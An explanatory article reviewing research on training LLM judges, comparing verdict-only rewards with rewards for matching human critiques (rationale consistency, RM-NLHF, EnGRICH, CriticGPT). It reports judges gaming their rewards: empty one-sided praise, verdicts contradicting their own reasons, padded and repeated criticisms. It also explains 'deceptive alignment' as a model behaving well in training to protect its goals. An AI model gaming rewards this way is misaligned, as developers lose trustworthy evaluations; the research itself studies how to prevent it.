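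The original GRPO formula can encourage long critiques when the verdict is wrong. It averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a wrong critique of 1,000 tokens receives half the penalty of a token in a wrong critique of 500. JudgeLRM's implementation leaves out this averaging, and TIR-Judge averages over all the tokens in the group instead. Neither change helps when a critique reaches the maximum length, because the output ends before the judge has given a verdict.

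## How a judge reaches correct verdicts with unsound critiques

If two judges are equally accurate, a reward that checks only the verdict scores them the same, however much their critiques differ. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, put this into an equation. Given a pair of answers ξ, the judge writes a critique r and then a verdict v. It earns 1 if v matches the label v* and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected reward is the probability of the labelled verdict, averaged over the training pairs:

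expected reward = average of π(v* | ξ)

π(v* | ξ) is the total probability that the judge reaches the labelled verdict v*, summed over every critique r it might write, so it does not depend on any particular r.

Verdict-only training can still improve critiques, as with the judge in the previous section that learned to recalculate answers. But it favors sound critiques only to the extent that they are rewarded more often than unsound ones (those that are false, miss the decisive differences or don't support their verdict). The difference can be small, because a judge choosing between two answers is often right by luck.

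### How often luck earns the reward

Suppose half of a judge's critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict 90% of the time. The other half are unsound and lead to the right verdict 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. Of every 100 critiques, 45 sound ones and 30 unsound ones earn the reward, so 40% of the rewarded critiques are unsound.

Unsound reasoning is much less likely to reach the correct answer by luck in mathematics problems with an open answer, where the solution has to end in one particular number or expression. If it did so 2% of the time, 45 sound solutions and one unsound one would earn the reward, so about 2% of the rewarded solutions would be unsound.

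| Per 100 rollouts, half of them sound | Choice between two answers | Open-answer mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and rewarded | 45 | 45 |
| Unsound and rewarded | 30 | 1 |
| Unsound share of rewarded rollouts | 40% | 2% |
| Average GRPO advantage of a sound rollout | 0.35 | 0.88 |

The last row applies GRPO's formula to the average success rates. With only two verdicts, training still favors sound critiques, but less than half as strongly. If unsound critiques led to correct verdicts 90% of the time, training would favor neither kind, and at 95% it would favor unsound ones. Real data can contain shortcuts this accurate, such as the chat-formatting marker that the RM-R1 paper reports in the Skywork pairs.

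According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, developers who train models on mathematics often drop multiple-choice and true-or-false questions for this reason, or rewrite them so the model must fill in the answer. A comparison of two answers can't be rewritten that way.

The same study used pairs from HelpSteer3 to estimate how often real judges' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The share was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. The figures for judges may be too high, because the study counted a critique as flawed if it didn't sufficiently match what human annotators wrote, even though it may have made other good points.

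Checking whether a critique supports its own verdict won't show whether the critique is sound. In *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of human preferences and reasons in seven languages, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave readers judges' critiques without the question or the answers and asked which answer each critique favored. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the readers recovered that wrong verdict from 87% of the critiques and the correct one from only 2%. Judges evidently write coherent arguments for whichever answer they choose, so a test of soundness must compare the critique with something outside it.

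### Turning human reasons into a checklist

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compare a judge's reasons with those of human annotators, a measure they call rationale consistency.

The researchers took 250 HelpSteer3 examples from each of four areas: general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the annotators' written feedback into separate points, merged duplicates, and dropped vague or contradictory remarks. They kept examples with three to seven points, averaging 4.4, and checked 93 examples by hand.

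In one example, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. Answer A suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains the difference between a metaphor and a literal claim. Answer B says that no sources support the story. The three annotators preferred B, and their feedback became three points: A's remark about Howe is unsupported, A never directly rejects the user's claim, and A's discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. GPT-5 discarded the comment that B is "less subjective" because it was a matter of opinion.

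For creative writing, the team made a second checklist from new data. Three annotators compared each of 350 pairs of texts, and the team kept the 207 pairs on which the annotators agreed.

### Matching the judge's reasons to the checklist

The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. For each human point, a second language model picks the judge's best-matching reason and scores the match from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A reason scores 0 if it contradicts the human point or is too vague, for instance if it calls an answer illogical without saying where.

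Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one human point. Otherwise a broad complaint, such as "A ignores the user's instructions", could match a missing name and a broken length limit at once. If S is the highest total score possible under this rule and n is the number of human points, then

rationale consistency = average of S / n over all examples

A pair of stories about characters from the manga *Naruto* shows how the score works. The annotators had three objections to the losing story, including that it gave a dragon the same name as an existing character. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right story, but it came closest to these objections when it noted that the other story "has a Hinata dragon", which earned 0.25. Its remark that the winner had a better plot earned nothing, so it scored 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 chose the same story, identified all three problems and scored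 100%.

The formula measures only how many of the human points the judge recovers. A judge that lists three of them and invents two faults scores the same as one that lists the same three and adds two valid observations. A high score therefore doesn't prove that everything in the critique is true.

### The test of 19 models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, most of them released during 2025, and had each list five reasons per pair. More accurate models generally had higher rationale consistency, but models with similar accuracy could differ widely. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. The two models' critiques of the advertisement for Tips come from this comparison. Gemini 3 Flash was likewise about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but much less consistent.

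The best models scored only about 0.4, partly because five reasons can cover at most 71% of a seven-point checklist. A second group of experts would also score below 1.0, because careful people notice different faults.

To check whether the scores depended on the model that did the matching, the researchers replaced Qwen3 Plus, which doesn't reason at length, with DeepSeek-R1, which does. The two sets of scores were almost identical (R² of 0.983, typical difference of 0.006). The rankings on HelpSteer3 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those on the creative-writing pairs, which had different annotators, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place in creative writing.

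These checks show that the matching is stable and that the ranking doesn't depend on one group of annotators. They can't show whether the checklists contain every good reason for preferring an answer, because both matching models used the same lists.

### What verdict-only training did to the critiques

The study's central experiment trained judges from the same starting models with two rewards, one based only on the verdict and one that also depended on how well the judge's reasons matched the human checklist. Both setups used GRPO with eight rollouts per pair and the same prompt to list specific reasons before the verdict.

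The table shows the judges' rationale consistency. DeepSeek-R1 did the matching for these scores, while a smaller Qwen model did it during training, so the gains can't come only from overfitting to the training matcher.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict-only reward | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Combined reward | 0.372 | 0.253 |

After training on verdicts alone, the match between the judge's reasons and human ones fell by 16% on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, and by 30% on creative writing. During training, this judge earned almost the same rewards for its verdicts as the judge trained with supervised critiques. Their scores for reasons diverged, which a developer tracking only verdict accuracy would have missed.

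Wang and colleagues also sorted the judges' reasons by type. Before training, most reasons cited concrete evidence, such as the location of an error. After verdict-only training, the judge relied more on claims that sounded professional but weren't specific (for example, that the code has a logical error) and on general remarks (for example, that response B is more detailed). With the combined reward, 98.7% of the reasons cited evidence.

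DeepSeek-R1 then tagged seven kinds of flaw, including contradictions, unverifiable claims and conclusions that don't follow. One-sided praise, where a reason praises one answer without comparing it to the other, changed the most. Its share rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% after verdict-only training. Unverifiable claims and reasons concerned only with style also became more common.

The researchers propose that checking an answer takes a lot of work and does little to raise the reward, so the judge switches to easier cues that work nearly as well. They also suggest that the judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. That would explain the drift, because a critique written to fit an earlier decision has no effect on the verdict, so the reward doesn't shape what the critique says. The data are consistent with this account, but we can't tell when the judge made its decision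 by counting flaws in the text.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found a similar contrast in vocabulary. A judge trained only on verdicts used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs, while one also rewarded for matching human critiques used 4,436. The verdict-only judge used words like "comprehensive" and "clear" more often, while the other used words like "incorrect" and "unusable" more often. The comparison doesn't include an untrained judge, so we can't tell whether the first judge's vocabulary shrank or the second's grew.

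### Multiplying the two rewards

The combined reward multiplies a verdict reward by a critique reward. The verdict reward is 1 or 0, as before. The critique reward is average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. For each of the judge's reasons that matches a human point, the formula calculates what share of the reasons up to and including that one are matches. It then adds these shares and divides by the number of human points.

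Suppose the annotators made four points and the judge lists five reasons, of which the first and third match. The share of reasons so far that match is 1/1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so the critique reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons matched instead, it would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. The formula therefore rewards the judge for putting the decisive reasons first. Adding unmatched reasons at the end doesn't lower the reward, so the formula does little to discourage padding or false claims there.

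The two rewards are multiplied, so the judge gets no reward if its verdict is wrong or if none of its reasons match. Multiplying them also makes more training pairs useful, because when all eight rollouts reach the right verdict, those with better reasons still get a higher reward.

The paper also tests rewarding the critique alone. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward no longer depended on the verdict. The paper calls this reward hacking but gives no figures. The result suggests that a judge with good reasons won't automatically draw the right conclusion from them.

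### Effects on accuracy and on policies

The combined reward also made the judges more accurate. The two starting models were Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict-only reward | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14B, combined reward | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30B, verdict-only reward | 84.9% | 75.7% |
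| 30B, combined reward | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The smaller judge gained 9.1 points on JudgeBench and the larger gained 6.3, although the paper's text puts both gains above 7. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose by 11.1 and 7.8 points. The larger judge's score on JudgeBench's coding pairs rose from 76.2% to 95.2%, but there are only 42 pairs, so the gain is eight verdicts. Mathematics scores improved less consistently. The larger judge's score didn't change on JudgeBench and fell slightly on RM-Bench.

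These benchmark results are the best evidence that matching human reasons teaches a judge more than how to write like an annotator. Both rewards led to about the same verdict accuracy on the training data, but the combined reward did better on other kinds of pairs. One would expect this if the verdict-only judge had learned shortcuts that work only on HelpSteer3. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause, however, since the combined reward also let the judge learn from pairs it already got right.

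The paper calls its results state of the art, but this holds only among the judges it compares. It leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar judges, the best of which scored higher on RM-Bench after training on far more pairs with labels alone. The paper's larger judge averaged 84.6% over the two benchmarks, narrowly ahead of the next best critique-writing judge at 83.8%.

Wang and colleagues then used the two larger judges to train policies. Each policy started from the same lightly fine-tuned Qwen model and trained for 90 steps. The table shows the policies' scores on the two parts of Arena-Hard v2.

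| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 41.1% |
| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Trained with the combined-reward judge | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The difference in creative writing is well outside the reported confidence intervals, but the intervals for hard prompts overlap. The researchers suggest that creative-writing prompts often include requirements that are easy to overlook, such as a word limit or an element the story must contain. A judge that doesn't check these requirements rewards the policy for ignoring them.

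The creative-writing gain is hard to reconcile with the judge's own scores in that area. Its rationale consistency on creative writing was 0.253, barely above the untrained model's 0.239 but about 50% higher than the verdict-only judge's 0.168. The combined reward therefore mainly prevented a decline. The checklists may also help explain why the improvement over the untrained model was small. Those used in training list only faults, while the printed examples from the creative-writing set also list strengths.

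### Valid reasons that the annotators did not give

Rationale consistency treats the annotators' reasons as the right ones. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that people can justify a preference in many valid ways and may leave some out. Sun and colleagues assess critiques without a human reference because a critique can resemble a human one and still rest on unsupported claims.

One of the Qwen team's examples illustrates the problem. A user asked for a list of moves for a video-game character called Valencia Inferno. The annotators objected that answer B got the name of the setting wrong, was inconsistently formatted, and left out a section on unique abilities. The untrained judge mentioned one of these three flaws and scored 0.33. The judge trained with the combined reward mentioned all three and scored 1.00.

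The verdict-only judge scored zero, and the paper presents its critique as a case of decline. The critique is more superficial than the others, but it has some value that the score doesn't reflect. Two of its criticisms are of real mistakes that the annotators didn't list: B contains the word "novelists" where it means "movelist" and misspells the character's name as "Valcia". The judge also noted that A includes all the required sections, which is close to the annotators' third point.

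In another example, a user wanted to stop a tool that converts old Python code from adding certain import lines. Answer A recommended a command-line flag that the annotators said was incorrect, but the verdict-only judge praised A for using the correct flag. The untrained judge had made the same mistake, so training didn't cause it, but the verdict-only reward didn't remove it. The judge trained with the combined reward criticized the flags in both answers.

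The instructions for making the checklists create a further bias because they limited GPT-5 to points about problems or errors. Under the combined reward, praise for the better answer therefore usually matched nothing on the checklist, so one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of the judge's reasons. This drop may reflect the format of the checklists as much as the quality of the judge's reasoning. The format can't explain the rise to 62.0% under the verdict-only reward, which didn't use the checklists.

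### Results from other teams

The combined reward did not improve accuracy in an outside test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges from two other starting models and averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, the judge rewarded for matching human reasons scored 65.9%, the same as the verdict-only judge. With Gemma3-12B, it scored 66.6% and the verdict-only judge scored 67.4%. Policies trained with the two Gemma judges also performed about equally, differing by less than 0.4 points on three benchmarks.

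However, the method needs human reasons, so it could use only the 12,000 pairs that had them, while the verdict-only judge trained on 60,000. The result could mean that human reasons make a pair about five times as useful, or that a developer with plenty of labels gains little from them. Deciding between these readings would require a test with equal data, and the Qwen team's comparison comes closest to that.

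Verdict-only training doesn't always make critiques worse, either. Sun and colleagues scored their own judges by average precision against the HelpSteer3 checklists, and the score rose slightly, from 0.206 to 0.221, when they trained without pairs of critiques that shared the same correct verdict. They used fine-tuning and DPO rather than reinforcement learning, and some of the training critiques came from GPT-4o. Their procedure may also have selected the remaining examples partly for critique quality. The result doesn't contradict the Qwen team's, but it suggests that the decline depends on how a judge is trained as well as on what the labels contain.

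### What the paper means by "deceptive alignment"

Wang and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a judge that gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a more alarming case, in which a model has goals of its own and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change those goals. The study doesn't test for such goals or for any intention to mislead. A judge can drift toward empty praise simply because the reward doesn't distinguish empty praise from careful checking.

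The evidence does not fully support even the weaker meaning. The study compares the reasons a judge writes with the reasons people gave, but a judge's written reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. A judge could count the characters in an advertisement correctly but mention only the emoji, or it could learn to cite the character count while still choosing by the heading. Changing the answers and checking whether the verdict changes would test more directly which reasons the judge relies on.

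## Rewarding agreement with human critiques

The Qwen team's combined reward compares a judge's reasons with those of human annotators. Some years earlier, OpenAI first trained models to imitate human critiques and then had people rate critiques that models wrote.

### Two critique models from OpenAI

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to write critiques like those of human labelers, who had pointed out flaws in a model's summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

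The aim was to help people evaluate answers, not to replace them. In the main experiment, labelers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques to read. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. Some summaries contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to notice, which labelers found 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The share of valid critiques was about the same in both groups (71% and 73%), so the labelers weren't accepting whatever the model suggested. But people found the model's critiques helpful much less often than human ones.

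The same models also learned to predict whether a summary had any flaws. Saunders and colleagues compared this skill with critique writing and found no clear sign that critique writing was catching up as models improved. Larger models apparently still recognized flaws that they didn't mention in their critiques. If so, a judge's critiques may not improve when its verdicts do.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning instead of imitation to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked their own description alongside three model-written critiques of the edited code. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained against it using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. CriticGPT gives no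 verdict, so it isn't a judge in the usual sense, but its reward depended entirely on the content of its critiques.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors. The human reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. People who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time. CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did, but contractors working with it invented fewer than the model alone and caught about as many real ones.

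### Scoring a critique against existing feedback

OpenAI spent several months collecting rankings of critiques for CriticGPT. A cheaper option is to use feedback that annotators have already written. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reuses the feedback in HelpSteer3, with a method called RM-NLHF. The paper also estimated how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques.

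During reinforcement learning, a judge writes too many critiques for people to check, so another model has to score them. The researchers tested several scoring methods on 49 critiques they had labelled correct or incorrect by hand. In one, they asked a model directly whether the critique was correct. In the others, they compared the critique's arguments with those in the human feedback and calculated an F1 score. Precision (P) is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one, recall (R) is the share of human arguments that the judge found, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R). The table shows how often each method agreed with the researchers' labels.

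| Scoring method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment without human feedback | 73.5% | 49.0% | 26.5% |
| F1 over all arguments | 85.7% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| F1 over core arguments only | 91.8% | 85.7% | 73.5% |

Human feedback helped the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, the most. Without it, the model did far worse than chance, perhaps because it approved most of the critiques. The researchers chose GPT-5 mini with core arguments as a compromise between accuracy and price. It was right on 42 of the 49 critiques, but with such a small sample, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. The comparison may also favor the F1 methods if the researchers relied on the human feedback when they labelled the critiques.

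A core argument is one strong enough to decide the verdict by itself. If the human points out a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, GPT-5 mini ignores the rest of the feedback. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same answer, so praise for A's detail doesn't match praise for B's detail.

A critique passes if its F1 score is above 0.5. Suppose the human feedback has two core arguments and the judge gives three. If two of them match, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8 and the critique passes. If only one matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the critique fails.

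### A bonus for correct verdicts with matching critiques

RM-NLHF adds this test to the ordinary verdict reward. An unreadable output earns −1, a wrong verdict earns 0 and a correct verdict earns 1. If the verdict is correct and the critique also passes, the judge earns a bonus, which the developer sets at up to 1 point.

The judge gets no bonus when its verdict is wrong, however good its critique looks. The researchers had found that wrong verdicts almost never came with sound critiques, so a critique that passes despite a wrong verdict has probably been scored incorrectly. When they gave the bonus regardless of the verdict, average accuracy fell by about 0.6 points, and the critiques' similarity to human ones stopped improving or declined late in training.

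The bonus matters most in groups where every verdict is correct. Suppose all eight rollouts reach the labelled verdict, four of the critiques pass, and the bonus is 0.5. A verdict-only reward would make every advantage zero. With the bonus, four rollouts receive a reward of 1.5 and four receive 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are +1 for the critiques that pass and −1 for the others.

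A bonus of 0.1 would produce the same advantages here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The size of the bonus matters only when some verdicts are wrong. If two of the eight are wrong and three of the six correct ones have passing critiques, a bonus of 0.5 gives advantages of 0.96 for a correct verdict with a passing critique, 0.11 for one without, and −1.61 for a wrong verdict. Training therefore strongly discourages correct verdicts without passing critiques on easy pairs, but slightly encourages them on harder pairs, where the judge still mainly needs to learn to get the verdict right.

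### Predicting the bonus where no human critique exists

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in RM-NLHF's training data have human critiques. In experiments, the researchers found that adding the bonus for these pairs and rewarding only the verdict on the rest worked worse than ignoring the human critiques altogether. They suggest that the two rewards conflict, since a critique of the same quality gets a higher reward on one part of the data than on the other.

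They train a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward a critique would have earned if there had been human feedback to compare it with. MetaRM takes the question, both answers and the judge's critique, and outputs a single number. Before reinforcement learning starts, the untrained judge writes eight critiques for each HelpSteer3 pair, GPT-5 mini scores them, and MetaRM learns to predict the scores.

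Each step of reinforcement learning then runs in this order:

1. The judge writes critiques for a batch that mixes both kinds of pair.
2. GPT-5 mini scores the critiques that have human feedback to match.
3. MetaRM trains on those new scores.
4. The updated MetaRM predicts a bonus for the remaining critiques, which counts only if the verdict is correct.
5. The judge trains on all the rewards together.

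MetaRM has to keep training because the judge's critiques change. A frozen copy started out about as accurate but got steadily worse as the judge's critiques grew less like the ones the copy had learned from. An ablation measured average accuracy over seven benchmarks with two starting models, one Qwen and one Llama.

| Reward on pairs without human critiques | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
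|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Frozen MetaRM and verdict | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Updated MetaRM and verdict | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated MetaRM alone | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Most of the improvement came from having a MetaRM, and updating it added less than a point. Dropping the verdict check made little difference to the Qwen judge but lowered the Llama judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 52.0% to 35.6%.

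### How much RM-NLHF gained

The paper reports an overall score of 64.8% for its 7-billion-parameter judge, but the seven benchmark scores it lists average 63.4%. A control judge trained on the same data but rewarded only for its verdicts averaged 61.6%. The gain from human critiques is therefore 1.9 points, not the 3.2 implied by the reported overall score, although the judge scored higher than the control on all seven benchmarks.

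The correction also weakens the paper's conclusion that MetaRM worked better when trained on HelpSteer3 alone. Training it on the label-only pairs as well, with verdicts as a rough guide, gave an average of 63.3%, so the two methods were practically tied.

The 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.0%, ahead of the version of RM-R1 built on the same starting model (70.4%) and a 70-billion-parameter scalar judge (71.8%). These judges were trained on different data, and the paper lists no verdict-only control at this size, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of human critiques than the smaller judge's result.

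The researchers also tested whether the critiques helped improve answers. Both 7-billion-parameter judges critiqued pairs of answers that RM-NLHF had selected, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to edit the answers, changing only what the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 coding problems, the edited answers were right 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the control's, a difference of eight problems. On MATH-500, the scores were 68.4% and 67.0%.

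The accuracy benefit nearly disappeared in an outside test. Li and colleagues retrained RM-NLHF on the 60,000-pair mixture they used for *EnGRICH*. Its accuracy was 0.3 points higher than that of a verdict-only reward with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points lower with Gemma3-12B.

### Where theory and practice part

An appendix to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* explains in theory why critiques need supervision. If x stands for the question and both answers, c for the critique and v for the verdict, the probability of a judge's whole output is

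P(c, v | x) = P(c | x) · P(v | x, c)

According to the paper, verdict labels supervise only the second factor, the step from critique to verdict, while human critiques supervise both. This is a simplification because reinforcement learning on verdicts also changes the first factor.

The researchers list two gaps between this theory and their method. Human critiques are expensive, and the method scored critiques incorrectly for about one in seven test examples. They say these scoring errors limit the judge's accuracy and make training less stable. They credit the rule against bonuses for wrong verdicts with keeping long runs under control. They leave open whether critique supervision needs human critiques.

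### Rubrics learned from 12,000 critiques

RM-NLHF reduces each human critique to a pass or a fail. In *EnGRICH* (October 2026), Li and colleagues argue that this wastes most of what the annotator wrote. Their method keeps each critique's individual points and uses them to score the judge and to help it revise.

The training data has 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a verdict label. Training also uses two helper models, together called MetaCritic, which aren't needed afterwards. One writes a rubric for each pair, listing up to five specific claims about the two answers that a good critique should cover. The other checks the judge's critique against each claim.

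For the rubric writer's initial training, a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into reference rubrics. The rubric writer learned to produce similar rubrics from the question and answers alone, so it can also write them for the 48,000 pairs that have no human critique.

The checker gives every point in the rubric one of three labels. Suppose a point states that answer B's multiplication is wrong. A critique that identifies the wrong product gets "match". One that only calls B less detailed gets "missing", and one that praises B's calculation gets "incorrect". If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the score is

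Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three matches, one missing point and one incorrect point, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If the judge had left out the incorrect claim, it would have three matches and two missing points, for a score of 6/8, or 0.75. Contradicting the rubric therefore lowers the score more than overlooking a point.

As in RM-NLHF, the score counts only when the verdict is correct, and it adds at most 0.5 to the reward. Li and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the bonus matters in every group. For example, if all eight rollouts in a group are correct, and four have perfect critiques while the other four have critiques that score zero, their advantages are +0.25 and −0.25.

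The rubric writer keeps learning during the judge's training. It writes several rubrics for each pair, each rubric is used to score the same eight critiques, and the rubrics that rank the critiques best earn the highest reward. On pairs with human critiques, the target ranking puts correct verdicts first and orders the rest by the reference rubric. On the other pairs, a rubric only has to score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. Verdict labels can't show which of two critiques with correct verdicts is sounder, so on most of the data that judgment depends on what the rubric writer learned from the 12,000 human critiques.

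### Revising a critique when every rollout is wrong

When all eight verdicts are wrong, no critique receives the bonus and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Li and colleagues use the rubric to recover some of these groups. They pick one of the eight critiques at random and show it to the judge again, along with the rubric and the checker's labels. They don't tell the judge the correct verdict or that its own was wrong. If the judge's revised critique ends in the correct verdict, it replaces the original in the group.

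A revision with a Keypoint-F1 of 0.67 earns a reward of 1.33, while the other seven critiques still earn 0. The mean is 0.17, so the revision's advantage is +1.17 and each of the others gets −0.17. Training then makes the judge more likely to write the revised critique when it sees only the question and the answers.

Guided revision is another form of hinted critique and carries some of the same risks. A rubric that lists two errors in B nearly reveals the verdict, and the method accepts any revision that reaches the label, whether or not the critique improved. Pairs on which all eight rollouts disagree with the label are also more likely than most to be mislabelled. When the label is wrong, guided revision would train the judge to argue for a verdict that it had correctly rejected in every rollout.

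### Results on seven benchmarks

The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks for judges built on two starting models. Each of the last four rows is for a version of EnGRICH with one part removed.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Fine-tuning on human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdict-only reward | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2% | 67.2% |
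| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH without the critique reward | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH without guided revision | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| EnGRICH with the rubric writer frozen | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| EnGRICH with critique supervision on 12,000 pairs only | 67.2% | 67.4% |

Training the judge models to imitate human critiques, the method Saunders and colleagues used, helped one model and hurt the other. Rewarding only the verdict worked better than imitation for both models. EnGRICH outperformed the verdict-only reward on all seven benchmarks with both models, by about 3 points on average.

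That gain depended on extending critique supervision to pairs without human critiques. When Li and colleagues limited this supervision to the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques, the Gemma judge was no better than with verdicts alone. Freezing the rubric writer hurt performance the most, making the Gemma judge slightly worse than the verdict-only one. The rubric writer evidently had to keep adapting to the judge and the other datasets, rather than only imitate human-derived rubrics.

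The critiques improved as well. With the full method, 28.1% of Qwen's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques, compared with 34.2% without the critique reward. For Gemma, the figures were 17.1% and 25.8%. However, this measure again depends on matching the human critique, which is close to what the reward trained the judge to do. The benchmark results are stronger evidence because most of them test verdicts on data with no connection to the HelpSteer3 annotators.

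Some of the advantage may come from the teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, which wrote the reference rubrics and supplied the labels used to train the checker. MetaCritic therefore learned some of a much stronger model's judgment, while the verdict-only judge had no such help. Separating the teacher's effect from that of the human critiques would require a version of EnGRICH in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote rubrics without seeing any human critiques.

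### The cost of human critiques

Writing 12,000 critiques at the pace of OpenAI's contractors would take 10,000 hours of skilled work. HelpSteer3's short justifications take much less work to write, but they leave more out.

Li and colleagues tested 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 labels. Accuracy and critique quality rose with each increase, so the experiment doesn't show when further critiques would stop being worth paying for.

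Scoring critiques adds computation to training. In RM-NLHF, it made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for the 32-billion-parameter one, even though it ran while the judge was writing, and the calls to GPT-5 mini cost extra. EnGRICH compares eight critiques with four rubrics for each pair, which takes up to 32 checks, plus one more if it accepts a revision. Neither method adds computation when the finished judge is run.

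### Disagreement and missing reasons

McAleese and colleagues report that contractors comparing critiques for CriticGPT's training agreed less often about which was better when the code had no planted bug to check against. Critics trained only on unmodified code did far worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that noisier rankings were the cause. Most preference data is like the unmodified code in that nobody knows in advance what is wrong with an answer.

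People also overlook many flaws. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, unaided labelers missed the planted flaw 73% of the time, despite instructions to list every flaw they could think of. A reference critique written by one of them would usually have lacked the most important point. Combining feedback from several annotators helps, but it can't add a flaw that none of them noticed.

RM-NLHF can penalize a judge for giving valid reasons that the annotators left out. Suppose the annotators name one fatal error, and the judge names it too but adds two other strong, valid reasons. Recall is 1 and precision is 1/3, so F1 is exactly 0.5, and the bonus requires more than 0.5. The judge would have earned the bonus if it had left out either extra reason.

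EnGRICH has the opposite weakness. Keypoint-F1 counts only points in the rubric, so it doesn't penalize the judge for extra reasons, whether valid or invented. The critique that scored 0.67 above would still score 0.67 if it also listed three faults that answer A doesn't have.

Annotators may also differ in what they value. RM-NLHF warns that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit groups with other regional or cultural preferences. A judge trained to match those critiques would learn the annotators' priorities along with their observations.

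### Longer critiques and repeated points

Rewarding a judge for covering the human points encourages it to write as many points as it can. RM-NLHF first scored critiques by recall alone, which had been the most accurate measure in the 49-example test when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all the arguments. The judge learned to produce a great many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark accuracy fell.

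Switching to F1 penalized irrelevant points, but late in long runs the judge began to exploit the reward in another way, by repeating the same criticism. The critiques became very long, and the critique reward rose while verdict accuracy fell. The researchers changed the scoring instructions so that GPT-5 mini first checks for repetition and gives a repetitive critique zero.

CriticGPT had the same tradeoff between coverage and accuracy. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues managed this tradeoff after training, by sampling 28 critiques for each piece of code and choosing the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and an adjustable bonus for each problem it raised. A larger bonus favors critiques that catch more bugs but also invent more. The researchers didn't know which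 setting would be best for training other models, because testing each one would have required a separate set of human ratings.

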